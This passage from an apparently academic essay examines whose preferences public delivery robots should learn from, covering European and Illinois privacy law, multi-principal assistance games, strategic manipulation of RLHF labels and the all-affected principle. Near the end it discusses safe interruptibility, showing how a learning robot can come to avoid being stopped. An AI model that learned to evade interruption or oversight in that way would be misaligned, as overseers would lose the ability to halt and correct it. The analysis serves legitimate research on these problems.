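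When a company relies on a legitimate interest to process people's data, they can object for reasons specific to their situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. They can often also have their data erased. Both rights are hard for a passer-by to use. She has to know that the robot learned from her, find out who runs it and help the company find her in the footage, perhaps by sending it a photograph of herself. If the company cannot identify her, it doesn't have to erase anything.

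Erasing the footage also leaves the lesson in place, the same difficulty that a learning robot would face if it asked for consent afterwards, as the Astor Place team did. Suppose a robot's score for stopping in a doorway is the average of 50 reactions and stands at −0.20. If the shopkeeper contributed −1, taking her out gives

(50 × −0.20 + 1) / 49 = −0.18

Deleting a bystander's reaction is simple if the company kept a record of which reaction was hers, but deleting such records early is normally good for privacy. If her scowl helped to train a neural network, removing its influence might require retraining the network. The law is also unsettled, because a trained policy may no longer contain information about any identifiable person.

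| Rule | Robot that infers displeasure from faces | Robot that measures only changes of path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act ban in workplaces and education (February 2025) | Applies there, except for medical or safety reasons | Does not apply |
| AI Act duty to inform people (August 2026) | Applies | Does not apply |
| AI Act high-risk rules (December 2027) | Apply | Do not apply on this ground |
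| GDPR (2018) | Applies | Applies if the data can identify people, as video often can |
| GDPR's special rules on biometric data | Apply if the robot recognises individuals | Apply if the robot recognises individuals |

European law thus gives companies a good reason to learn from people's paths instead of their faces. But a robot that measures paths has no more permission to learn from people than one that reads faces. The law mainly regulates the use of information about people and has no separate category for using them to teach a robot.

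### A written release in Illinois

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but Illinois has had a biometric privacy law since 2008. Before a private company collects a scan of someone's "face geometry", it must tell them in writing why it is collecting the scan and how long it will keep it, and obtain a written release. The law is stricter than European law in that a company can't rely on an alternative like legitimate interest, and no delivery company could collect a signature from everyone its robots pass in Chicago. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it broke the law intentionally or recklessly.

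The law may not cover a robot that reads expressions. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a man who didn't use Facebook sued because its software had analysed his face in photographs that friends had uploaded. A federal appeals court rejected the argument that the law doesn't protect strangers whose consent a company can't practically get. He still lost, because the numbers the software had computed from his face couldn't identify him. On that reasoning, which doesn't bind the Illinois courts, a robot could measure a frown without a release as long as the measurements couldn't identify anyone. The law doesn't regulate inferences about emotion as such, or learning from the detours people take.

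### Unpaid work or ordinary courtesy

People also help robots physically, by pushing them out of snow or clearing their path. Dobrosovestnova, one of the researchers who interviewed Starship's staff, studied such encounters with the company's robots in Tallinn. *Inconsequential encounters* (Dobrosovestnova, 2025) reports that people can see this help as care, as work or as an unnecessary dependency.

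One argument for calling this help work is that the company benefits from it. A stranger who frees a stuck robot saves the company money, because it would otherwise have to send someone or lose the order, but the stranger receives nothing. If each robot in a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 needed one two-minute push a day, strangers would provide 100 hours of help daily, or more than twelve full working days, even if nobody gave more than two minutes. If the company comes to rely on this help, it has less reason to build robots that don't get stuck.

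On the other hand, someone who holds a door open for a courier also saves a company money, and people don't usually call that unpaid labour. Dobrosovestnova found that people saw the Starship robots as purposeful and almost social, and that the robots fostered pride. Helping can be a small pleasure, and calling it exploitation would misdescribe what many helpers think they are doing.

The courtesy argument is convincing when people help knowingly, occasionally and by choice, but weaker when they have to deal with robots as part of their day. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) interviewed more than 30 "involuntary contributors" in Seoul, including sanitation workers, delivery riders and building managers who regularly shared space with delivery robots. Shop staff had to carry orders outside, load them and answer repeated alerts from a separate app. Employees of the robot operators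 followed the machines in casual clothes and hid from customers so that the deliveries would look autonomous.

The argument hardly works for ambient feedback. A person who frees a robot from a snowdrift knows she is helping and can stop whenever she likes, but someone whose scowl trains a robot doesn't know she is helping, so the scowl can't be a courtesy. The benefit also lasts longer, since a push helps one robot once, while a lesson can improve every robot in the fleet.

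### Asking for directions in Munich

A robot can avoid much of this by asking. The Autonomous City Explorer, built at the Technical University of Munich, set out from there for Marienplatz, the city's central square, about 1.5 kilometres away. With no map or GPS, it had to ask pedestrians the way. Popular Science's *Robot of the Week* (2009) reports that 38 people chose to speak to it, and it reached the square.

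Bauer, Wollherr and Buss (2009) explain that the robot stored people's directions as a route graph, a network of places and the connections between them. It used the graph to navigate and to give feedback to the person it was talking to, who then had some chance to notice a misunderstanding.

Someone once gave the robot wrong directions. It followed them until it came to an obstacle, then asked again, and the new directions put it back on course. This worked because the obstacle had exposed the mistake. If the wrong turn had led down a long, open street, the robot might have gone much further before asking again. The team was still working on a way to check whether an answer was plausible.

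Directions are evidence about the world, so it would make sense to compare several people's answers. Suppose the choice is between left and right, and each person is independently correct 90% of the time. The robot asks two people and consults a third only if they disagree. It then goes the right way with probability

0.9² + (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.972

The robot needs the third person 18% of the time, so it asks 2.18 people per junction on average. That cuts the error rate from 10% to under 3%, but takes up the time of more than twice as many people.

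### Asking for help in Sydney

The Sydney robot that revealed its uncertainty through a pair of lenses gives a better idea of how many people ignore a request. Yu and colleagues ran it for 15.5 hours at three places on a university campus, and people helped 29 times. Multiplying their estimates of foot traffic by the hours at each place gives a rough response rate:

| Location | People passing | Times someone helped | People passing per instance of help |
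| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pavement at the corner of the campus | 2,850 | 14 | 200 |
| Main pedestrian path | 9,300 | 10 | 930 |
| Courtyard | 1,050 | 5 | 210 |

These figures make people look less helpful than they were. The robot wasn't asking the whole time, 17 of the 29 instances involved groups, and the traffic estimates come from 15 minutes of video per location. Even so, only a tiny fraction of passersby took part.

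The team interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and moved on, all of whom would have looked indifferent to a robot. Nine hadn't realised it needed help, and three were in a hurry. The other nine understood that it was in difficulty but didn't help, mostly because the robot was someone else's property or because they felt unqualified. One thought it would be rude to touch it.

Part of the difficulty was deliberate. Yu and colleagues avoided spoken requests because they can make people feel obliged to help, and bystanders in their earlier laboratory work had found them impolite. A discreet request leaves people freer to refuse, but many won't realise they are being asked. To use the lenses, people also had to be able to see and bend down, which excludes some of those most affected by a robot on the pavement.

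Most of the helpers told the robot it could go ahead, and a few cleared the leaves or pushed it. Four said they had helped partly because they thought their answers would train it. One explained that "it helps the robot to learn, so it can evolve faster". They were mistaken, since a hidden person drove the robot and it learned nothing. Their mistake was harmless, but it illustrates a real problem with consent, because they had willingly agreed to teach based on a guess about what the robot did with their answers. An operator could just as easily benefit from the opposite mistake, by letting people think they were only helping a robot past a puddle while it stored their voices for training.

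Asking openly still comes much closer to consent than reading faces does, because people know that the robot is asking them for something and can walk on. But the robot then gets answers mainly from people who are curious, unhurried and well disposed towards it. This bias matters little when the robot asks whether a puddle is safe to cross, but a great deal when it asks whether it is a nuisance, because the people most likely to say yes may already have avoided it.

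## Assistance games with several principals

Someone who knows that a robot is weighing her wishes against other people's may do better by exaggerating her own, so asking people openly what they want does not guarantee an honest answer. Computer scientists have studied this problem with assistance games, in which a robot serves people whose reward functions it must infer from what they do. Most of the results are theorems or small simulations, not experiments in public places.

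### One person and one robot

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game for one person and one robot:

⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The states S, transition probabilities T, starting probabilities P₀ and discount factor γ mean the same as in EMPATHIC's definition, except that T depends on the actions of both the person (Aᴴ) and the robot (Aᴿ). The reward function R depends on a parameter θ, drawn from a set Θ, which describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but the person and the robot receive the same reward. A robot that watches someone make coffee should therefore learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee itself.

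The shared reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. In an example from the paper, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this would infer only that θ was below 0.5. If all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, it would make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot can infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

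The robot can benefit from this kind of teaching only if it expects it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) analysed a block-building game with two possible target shapes. If the robot assumed the person was acting as if she were alone, and started out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, it could end up building that shape whatever she did.

Larger games are becoming practical. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. With its help, a simulated person needed an average of 158 building actions instead of 200, and real players also needed fewer. For games played repeatedly, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods by which both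 sides can learn to get, in the long run, about 63% of the best possible reward. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. All of this work depends on the person and the robot having the same goal.

### Several people with different payoffs

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to N people, each with a private reward function Rᵢ. In the version they analyse, the robot watches each person demonstrate a task and then chooses its own course of action τ to maximise the sum

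R₁(τ) + R₂(τ) + … + R_N(τ)

The paper judges τ by the sum of everyone's utilities, though it mentions judging it by whoever fares worst as an alternative. The robot cares about the whole sum, while each person cares only about their own utility, so the game is no longer fully cooperative.

Suppose a robot can do A, B or C, and asks two people how much each action is worth to them. The payoffs are invented:

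| Action | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum of honest reports | Sum if person 1 reports 0 for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If both people report honestly, the robot does B. If person 1 reports 0 for B, the robot does A, so person 1 gets 1.0 instead of 0.8 and person 2 loses 0.7. Any report below 0.3 for B would have the same effect.

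The same lie can backfire. Suppose person 2 had reported 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.0 for C. If person 1 reported honestly, B would still win, with a sum of 1.3. But if person 1 reported 0 for B, A and C would tie at 1.0, and a coin toss between them is worth only 0.5 to person 1. If reports must be between 0 and 1, person 1 does best by reporting less than 0.3 for B in the original case and more than 0.5 in this one. No single report is best in both cases, so person 1 has to guess what person 2 will report.

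### Gibbard's theorem

In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) proved that nearly every method of collective decision has this problem. If a method selects one outcome from people's ranked ballots without using chance, and people may hold any preferences, then either someone can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, or one person always gets their first choice among the possible outcomes, or there are at most two possible outcomes. Gibbard's more general version covers any procedure in which the outcome depends on what people do, including reporting numbers or demonstrating a route. Unless one person controls the outcome or there are at most two possible outcomes, no such procedure can guarantee everyone a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

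The theorem implies only that lying would sometimes help the person who lies. It does not apply to votes between two options, so a robot that only had to choose between waiting and backing up could take a majority vote without giving anyone a reason to lie.

Adding chance to voting has limited benefits. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) gives the example of drawing one ballot from a hat and following it. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn. Cobot mixed its users' policies in a similar way. But Gibbard proved that any method that mixes voting with chance and never rewards lying amounts to a lottery between methods that depend on only one person's ballot and methods that allow only two outcomes. In the example above, drawing a ballot would select A half the time, even though B is much better for the two people together.

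People can demonstrate strategically, just as they can vote strategically. A common way for a robot to learn from several demonstrations is to match their average. Suppose one person wants a cleaning robot to spend 20% of its time in the kitchen and another wants 60%. If both demonstrate honestly, it spends 40% there. But if the second person spends the whole demonstration in the kitchen, the average rises to 60%, exactly what they wanted. Fickinger and colleagues showed that a computer can quickly find the best misleading demonstration even in more complicated tasks, so the difficulty of cheating offers little protection.

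### Making it costly to mislead

Demonstrating a task can also bring a person direct benefits. Somebody who picks fruit to show a robot which kind she likes gets to keep the fruit, and if she picks the wrong kind to mislead it, she has to live with that. Fickinger and colleagues model this by having person i maximise

β Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))]

Here τᵢ is her own demonstration, τ₋ᵢ is everyone else's, and g is the robot's method of turning demonstrations into behaviour. The first term is what she earns from her own work, and the second is what she expects from the robot. β is the weight she puts on her own work.

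They call a game "collegial" if people earn a sufficient fraction of the rewards through their own actions. If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, they prove that β > M makes every method straightforward, meaning that each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. For rewards that need not be whole numbers, the condition is β > M/γ, where γ is now the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. For a single decision, this works because misleading the robot loses a person at least βγ and gains them at most M. With the payoffs in the table, M is 1 and γ is 0.2, so β must be above 5, which means people would have to care more than five times as much about their own work as about what the robot did afterwards.

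A smaller β still reduces manipulation. Suppose three people vote on three actions, the most popular wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. One voter values A at 0.5, B at 0.4 and C at 0.1, and the other two vote for B and C. Voting for A produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average to this voter, while voting for B gives 0.4. If voters only state their choice, this voter should abandon A. But if voting for an action means doing it once, with β = 1, the voter also loses 0.1 by doing B instead of A, which is more than the 0.07 gained from the result. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that in votes of this kind, the share of possible preferences that allow manipulation falls from a third at β = 0 to a ninth at β = 1.

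The robot may learn too little even from honest demonstrations. In the table, person 1 likes A best and would honestly demonstrate it, so the robot would never discover that B is almost as good for them. To address this, Fickinger and colleagues propose that people take turns choosing actions over several rounds. The robot carries out a person's choice only if that person has not chosen it before. People who prefer earlier rewards will therefore choose their favourite first, their next favourite second, and so on. Each choice gives the action one point in the first round, half a point in the second and a third in the third.

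If person 2 chooses B before C, A gets 1.33 points, B gets 1.5 and C gets 0.83. Half the time the robot stops early and picks an action at random. Otherwise it draws one with probabilities proportional to the points. Overall, B has a 37% chance of being picked, A 35% and C 28%. The expected sum of payoffs is 1.30, compared with 1.27 for a purely random choice and 1.7 for always choosing B. The method has a proven worst-case guarantee, but here it gives up nearly all the benefit of knowing people's preferences in order to keep them honest.

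### Training on feedback from people who disagree

Much of the recent theory concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train chatbots. Labellers compare pairs of outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) assumes that labellers answer strategically once they understand how the system combines their answers. If so, a robot operator who explains to the public how its robots learn would also help anyone who wanted to exploit them.

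*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how one labeller can exploit such a system. If we call the example's unnamed features speed and space, one labeller cares only about a robot's speed and the other only about how much space it leaves. Behaviour *a* scores 0.5 on both, and behaviour *b* scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on space. Adding up honest preferences gives *a* a total of 1.0 and *b* 0.75, so the robot chooses *a*. But the first labeller can pretend to dislike space as much as the other likes it. The preferences about space then cancel out, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the robot chooses *b*.

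Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k labellers, any fully strategyproof method, one in which nobody can gain by misreporting, may achieve only 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, or about 8% with twelve labellers.

Their own method lets labellers gain a little by lying in exchange for better results. It estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature, takes the median for each feature, and then plans cautiously in case the estimates are wrong. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks towards zero as each labeller makes more comparisons. If the number of labellers also grows, the policy approaches the best one.

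These guarantees assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the available policies can produce any combination of those features within fixed limits, and that the labellers represent the population. The proof also assumes that the median preference is close to the average when there are many labellers. This may not hold on a pavement where most people are mildly amused and a few are trapped. The median had the same weakness as a defence against saboteurs.

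*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that preferences are weighted sums of fixed features, but takes people's reported preferences as given instead of estimating them from comparisons. With preferences restricted in this way, more methods give people no reason to misreport than Gibbard's theorem allows for unrestricted preferences. In one such method, people vote separately on each decision the system will face. Only the direction of a preference counts, so nobody gains by exaggerating its strength.

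However, the strength of people's preferences sometimes matters. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that drawing one person at random and following their preferences, which is also strategyproof, can lose almost all of the achievable welfare. The worst case arises when a small group has a very strong preference and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. They did not find this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems, where the losses were limited. But a wheelchair user surrounded by mildly impatient pedestrians closely matches the worst case.

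Wojtowicz and colleagues also propose a floor below which no person's welfare may fall. In data from 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, ordinary RLHF left some worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The floor prevented this, though it lowered average welfare somewhat. It gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it, which would help the wheelchair user. However, the proofs of honesty cover the voting methods but not the floor, and extra weight for people who would suffer gives everyone a reason to exaggerate how much they would suffer.

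Payments can also encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes schemes that pay people for truthful answers even when nobody can check them immediately. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026), people rank items and earn more when their rankings agree with other people's. Honesty is the best strategy if people's private information is related in a certain way. This could suit questions of fact, such as which of three routes is the iciest. It would work badly for asking whether the robot is in the way, because a wheelchair user would earn more by agreeing with the people who could walk round it.

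### Comparing one person's payoff with another's

Shelton's argument that rewards from different people are not comparable applies to these payoffs too, because a person's choices cannot be used to put their payoffs on the same scale as anyone else's. If all of person 1's payoffs in the table were multiplied by ten, to give 10, 8 and 0, person 1 would behave exactly as before, still preferring A to B and B to C, and still taking B over a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C. But the sums would now be 10.2 for A, 8.9 for B and 0.9 for C, so the robot would do A instead of B.

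Somebody therefore has to choose the scale. In an earlier version of the theory, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) assume that each person's payoffs over all the actions add up to 1. Like Shelton's equal budgets of influence, this leaves out how much each person has at stake. Suppose backing up is worth 10 to a wheelchair user and nothing to three other people, who would each get 1 if the robot stayed put. With the raw payoffs, backing up wins by 10 to 3. Scaling reduces her 10 to 1, so staying put wins by 3 to 1.

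An operator could instead set the scale by judging what is at stake, for instance by deciding that being trapped for a minute is ten times as bad as waiting a minute longer for dinner. That seems more reasonable than treating every stake as equal. But this is the operator's ethical judgement, which the robot can't learn by watching people more closely.

### When the people are passers-by

The theory fits best where the robot's principals are known and involved in its task. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a case study of this kind, in which an assistive robot mediates between a caregiver and the person receiving care during a frailty assessment.

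Passers-by usually take no part in a delivery, so they don't reveal their preferences about it through work that benefits them. The effort needed to fake a reaction can still help the robot judge its honesty. Changes of path are somewhat harder to fake than expressions, because a detour takes a few seconds of the person's own time and a scowl takes almost none. But losing a few seconds is a weak deterrent if the robot will act for a long time on what it learns. A shopkeeper who wanted the robots gone might make a pointless detour every morning for a week if that kept them away from the door for a year. Fickinger and colleagues' earlier model includes this effect, since a person's own demonstration matters less to that person the more often the robot acts afterwards.

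Fickinger and colleagues similarly argue that Tay's problem would not have occurred if it had learned from people's work accounts instead of anonymous ones, because users would have had more to lose by posting abuse. That may be right, but people with sincere complaints about their employer would have kept quiet too.

Both versions of the model also start with a fixed list of N people. If an operator lists only itself and its customers, the robot can learn their preferences without error, maximise the sum exactly, and still leave a wheelchair user stuck on the pavement. Listing everyone nearby would include her, but it would also count the pleasure of anyone who enjoyed seeing her stuck. Someone must therefore decide whose preferences count before the model can aggregate them. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address the governance question of who should set people's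 weights. Their proof that nobody gains by lying under a random draw holds for any fixed set of weights, including one that gives the wheelchair user a weight of zero.

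## Five rules for choosing whom to learn from, applied to one encounter

Operators can use several rules to decide whose preferences count. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a narrow stretch of pavement with four people on it. It can squeeze past them or wait at a wider spot until they have come through. It starts to squeeze past, and its cameras record how they react.

A wheelchair user grimaces because the robot has left her one wheel's width from the kerb. Two teenagers find this funny. A commuter has to press against a fence but doesn't look up from a phone. The customer, who is indoors, would get dinner a minute sooner.

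In the table, a person's stake is what they really gain or lose if the robot squeezes past instead of waiting. All the numbers are invented.

| Person | Visible reaction | Stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair user | −1 | −10 |
| First teenager | +1 | 0 |
| Second teenager | +1 | 0 |
| Commuter | 0 | −0.5 |
| Customer | None | +1 |

The operator could adopt any of five rules:

| Rule | Calculation | What the robot does |
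| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Serve only the customer | +1 | Squeezes past |
| 2. Count all visible reactions equally | (−1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = +0.25 | Squeezes past |
| 3. Weigh the stakes of everyone affected | −10 + 0 + 0 − 0.5 + 1 = −9.5 | Waits |
| 4. Let anyone's distress stop the robot, but don't train on it | None | Stops this time |
| 5. Learn nothing on the street, and have the operator review reactions and complaints later | None | Whatever its current policy is |

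### Serving only the customer

The best reason to learn only from the customer is that customers and delivery companies have obligations to each other. The customer has paid, can ask for a refund, and can lose their account for misusing the service. A stranger on the pavement has no agreement with the company and wouldn't have to answer for anything harmful the robot learned from them.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, also ties influence to responsibility. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of principal whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should generally trust them in roughly that order, which reflects their roles and how responsible and accountable they are. If Claude negotiates for someone, it should be honest and considerate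 towards the other party, but not represent that party's interests.

This is a reason to give customers more say than bystanders, but not to ignore bystanders. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about the wellbeing of people who aren't its principals. A robot designed on the same lines would wait, because saving a customer one minute doesn't justify pushing somebody towards a kerb. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also counts the people an AI system affects as principals, and treats alignment as a negotiation among groups whose values may conflict. The comparison with a negotiation has limits, since a negotiator can usually refuse a bad deal and the wheelchair user is stuck.

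Learning from the customer alone requires very little measurement, because a delivery time and a rating are enough. But the customer can't see how the robot behaves on the pavement. She might be appalled if she knew, yet her rating would reflect only that dinner came early. The operator therefore has much of the power, because it decides what the app shows her and what it asks her to rate.

### Counting every visible reaction equally

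If every reaction counts the same, nobody at the company has to judge whose problem is more serious, so nobody can tilt that judgement in the company's favour. The robot also doesn't need to identify anyone, because it only has to detect that people are present and whether they look pleased.

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin defends letting people vote even on decisions in which they have nothing at stake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) tests his argument on a decision that matters to a thousand voters but not to a million others. Under Goodin's assumptions, the million would vote more or less at random and split about evenly, so the thousand would decide the result.

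However, random votes don't cancel exactly. If a million people vote by tossing coins, the margin between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 1,000 votes, so a thousand people who all agreed would lose about 16% of the time. Lagerspetz's more basic objection is that people with no significant interest in a decision often vote on trivial or mistaken interests, old prejudices, or "nosy" preferences about how others should live, rather than at random.

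The teenagers' reactions weren't independent, because both were laughing at the same thing. If they had been independent, and each teenager had been equally likely to smile or frown, the four reactions would have had a negative total three times out of four. The wheelchair user had a say and lost. For cases like this, *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) asks supporters of democratic approaches to decide whether they are claiming that people with a say typically end up better off, or that they do in a particular case.

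Counting whoever is visible also leaves out the customer, who does have a stake. In a later chapter on voting, "Proximity Principle, Adieu", Goodin argues that physical nearness was only a stand-in for things that matter morally, such as how often and how deeply people's lives interact (in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Fung and Gray, 2024). Being in front of a robot's camera is a similar stand-in and not a very good one.

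The rule gives more influence to people who are expressive, arrive in groups, or happen to be looking. If the commuter had glanced up and frowned, the mean would have fallen from +0.25 to 0.

### Weighing everyone's stake

The all-affected principle is the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that many people trace its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who also had doubts about where it would lead. In one version, people's influence should be proportional to how much the decision affects them.

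Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend that version with an example in which three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to one person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three fail by two to one. If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, all three pass, and everyone gets their way on the decision that matters most to them. They base the case for weighting on personal autonomy, the idea that people should have some control over their own lives. They also quote the philosophers Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who warn that under equal power "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes".

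In the pavement encounter, the stakes add up to 11.5 if we ignore their signs, so the wheelchair user would have 87% of the voting power. That seems right for a decision that could tip her into the road.

Deciding where the list of affected people ends is harder. If only people whom the chosen action affected had a say, the robot would have to choose before it knew whom to count. Goodin's solution, as Lagerspetz explains it, is to include everyone whom any of the options could affect. But the robot could spend the same minute on another order or another street, and the company could spend the money on human couriers, so everyone those options could affect would count too. Goodin accepts that the principle, applied consistently, would give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world", and that this is impractical. An operator would have to cut the list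 off somewhere, perhaps at the customer and anyone within ten metres. Lagerspetz points out that the principle can't guide that choice, since no boundary is justified under it.

Other critics doubt that being affected gives people a right to a say. Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer matters greatly to all of them, but hardly anyone thinks they should have a vote on it, or even a small fraction of one. Stilz argues that individuals and organisations are entitled to make some decisions alone, within limits set by justice.

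A delivery company could likewise claim that how it drives its robots is its own business. That claim is weaker on a pavement, which the company doesn't own and the wheelchair user has every right to use. Still, on this view she is entitled to a limit on what the company may do to her, but not to a share in running its deliveries.

The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to the people who have to obey a decision. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds it more plausible because people whom a government can coerce risk domination, and a vote gives them some protection. Nobody is legally bound to obey a delivery robot, so under this principle pedestrians would have no say in how it drives, but they would have a say in the laws that allow it on the pavement.

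Miller doesn't think the all-subjected principle covers every case. If a residents' association decides to plant trees and repaint buildings, the people who live there should be able to take part, even though the association can't compel anyone to do anything. A company that fills a street with robots seems similar. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties of its own and might work best as one part of the all-affected principle.

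A robot that adds up stakes considers people's interests but doesn't give them a say. Consideration may be what they are owed. Miller uses the example of job applicants, who have a lot at stake and are entitled to impartial treatment, but not to a seat on the selection committee. The wheelchair user probably cares much more about getting past safely than about voting. But whoever sets the −10 has most of the power. Stilz notes that a benevolent monarch could consider all his subjects' interests and still leave them powerless.

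To set the rule's weights properly, Angell and Huseby would also need to know how many of each person's interests a decision affects, how important those interests are to that person, and how much the decision affects them. A grimace doesn't reliably reveal any of this. If the robot used visible reactions in place of the bystanders' stakes and added the customer's +1, it would get +2 instead of −9.5 and squeeze past.

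The robot may not need precise figures. With the other stakes as given, waiting is better whenever squeezing past makes the wheelchair user worse off by more than 0.5. Even an estimate twenty times too low would only produce a tie. The robot could estimate the harm closely enough by measuring the gap and detecting the kerb.

Adding up stakes can still go badly wrong if trivial ones count. Suppose the operator valued each onlooker's amusement at 0.1 instead of 0. With 96 amused onlookers, including the teenagers, the total would rise from −9.5 to +0.1 and the robot would squeeze past. Lagerspetz assumes that only harms can create a right to participate. This rule would exclude the onlookers' amusement, but also the customer's earlier dinner, unless a late dinner counts as a harm.

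### Letting anyone stop the robot

An operator could let anybody on the pavement stop the robot without letting them train it. The robot could then stop without checking who the person was, what they had at stake or whether they were sincere, because a mistaken stop usually causes only a short delay. A saboteur could delay one delivery but couldn't change how the robot treated the next pedestrian.

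Askell and colleagues at Anthropic similarly want Claude to be more cautious about requests that loosen its behaviour than about requests that restrain it. If an unverified message tells Claude not to curse, Claude can comply, because it would do the same for any user. They also want Claude to comply when Anthropic genuinely asks it to stop or pause, and describe stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful. They don't give strangers that power, but giving it to them is easier to justify for a robot on a pavement, where a stranger may be the only person who can see that something is wrong.

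A robot can do harm by stopping. If it freezes halfway past the wheelchair user, it traps her. "Stop" would have to mean backing up to the nearest place where it blocks nobody, so the robot would need to measure the space around it as well as recognise distress.

Keeping stops from training the robot is also difficult. Even if the robot never treats a grimace as a penalty, a stop delays the delivery, and a robot that learns from delivery times may learn to avoid being stopped. Computer scientists call the solution safe interruptibility. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim as an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a more exact definition from earlier work by Orseau and Armstrong, in which the agent should, despite the interruptions, learn a policy that would be optimal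 if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Some standard learning methods meet this condition and others don't. After an action that brings reward r and leads to state s′, two common methods revise their estimate of the action's value towards these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes there, even if somebody forced it to. Suppose that on the narrow stretch, carrying on is worth 8, waiting is worth 5, and people make the robot wait half the time. With γ at 0.9 and no immediate reward, Q-learning values entering the street at 0.9 × 8, or 7.2. Sarsa's estimate averages 0.9 × (8 + 5)/2, or 5.85. If a detour is worth 6.5, the Sarsa robot will learn to take the detour and the Q-learning robot will keep using the street.

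If the robot takes the detour, which may seem considerate, anybody who stops it often enough can train it after all, including a shopkeeper who wants it gone.

The Q-learning robot has the opposite problem. It still assigns a higher value to squeezing past than to waiting, so it will try again tomorrow, and the wheelchair user will have to look distressed every time she meets it. The rule doesn't protect people who hide their feelings or notice the danger too late. It gives everyone on the pavement a little influence over what the robot does at that moment, but leaves its future behaviour to whoever sets its reward function.

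### Leaving the learning to later review

If the robot learns nothing on the street, employees can review the recordings and complaints and decide what to change. This rule is closest to what Starship Technologies and Serve Robotics say they already do. A reviewer can see that the teenagers were laughing at the wheelchair user's difficulty, read a letter from someone who no longer uses the street, and remove the route from the map, which the robot couldn't do itself.

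Stilz offers some support for a process like this with an example in which factories in Peru pollute the air of Bolivia, which has a third as many people. If nearly all Peruvians want the factories to keep running, a joint vote won't help the Bolivians. A commission that heard their case and let them appeal, but gave them no direct influence over the decision, might treat them more fairly. The wheelchair user is also outnumbered, and might likewise do better with a fair hearing than with a vote.

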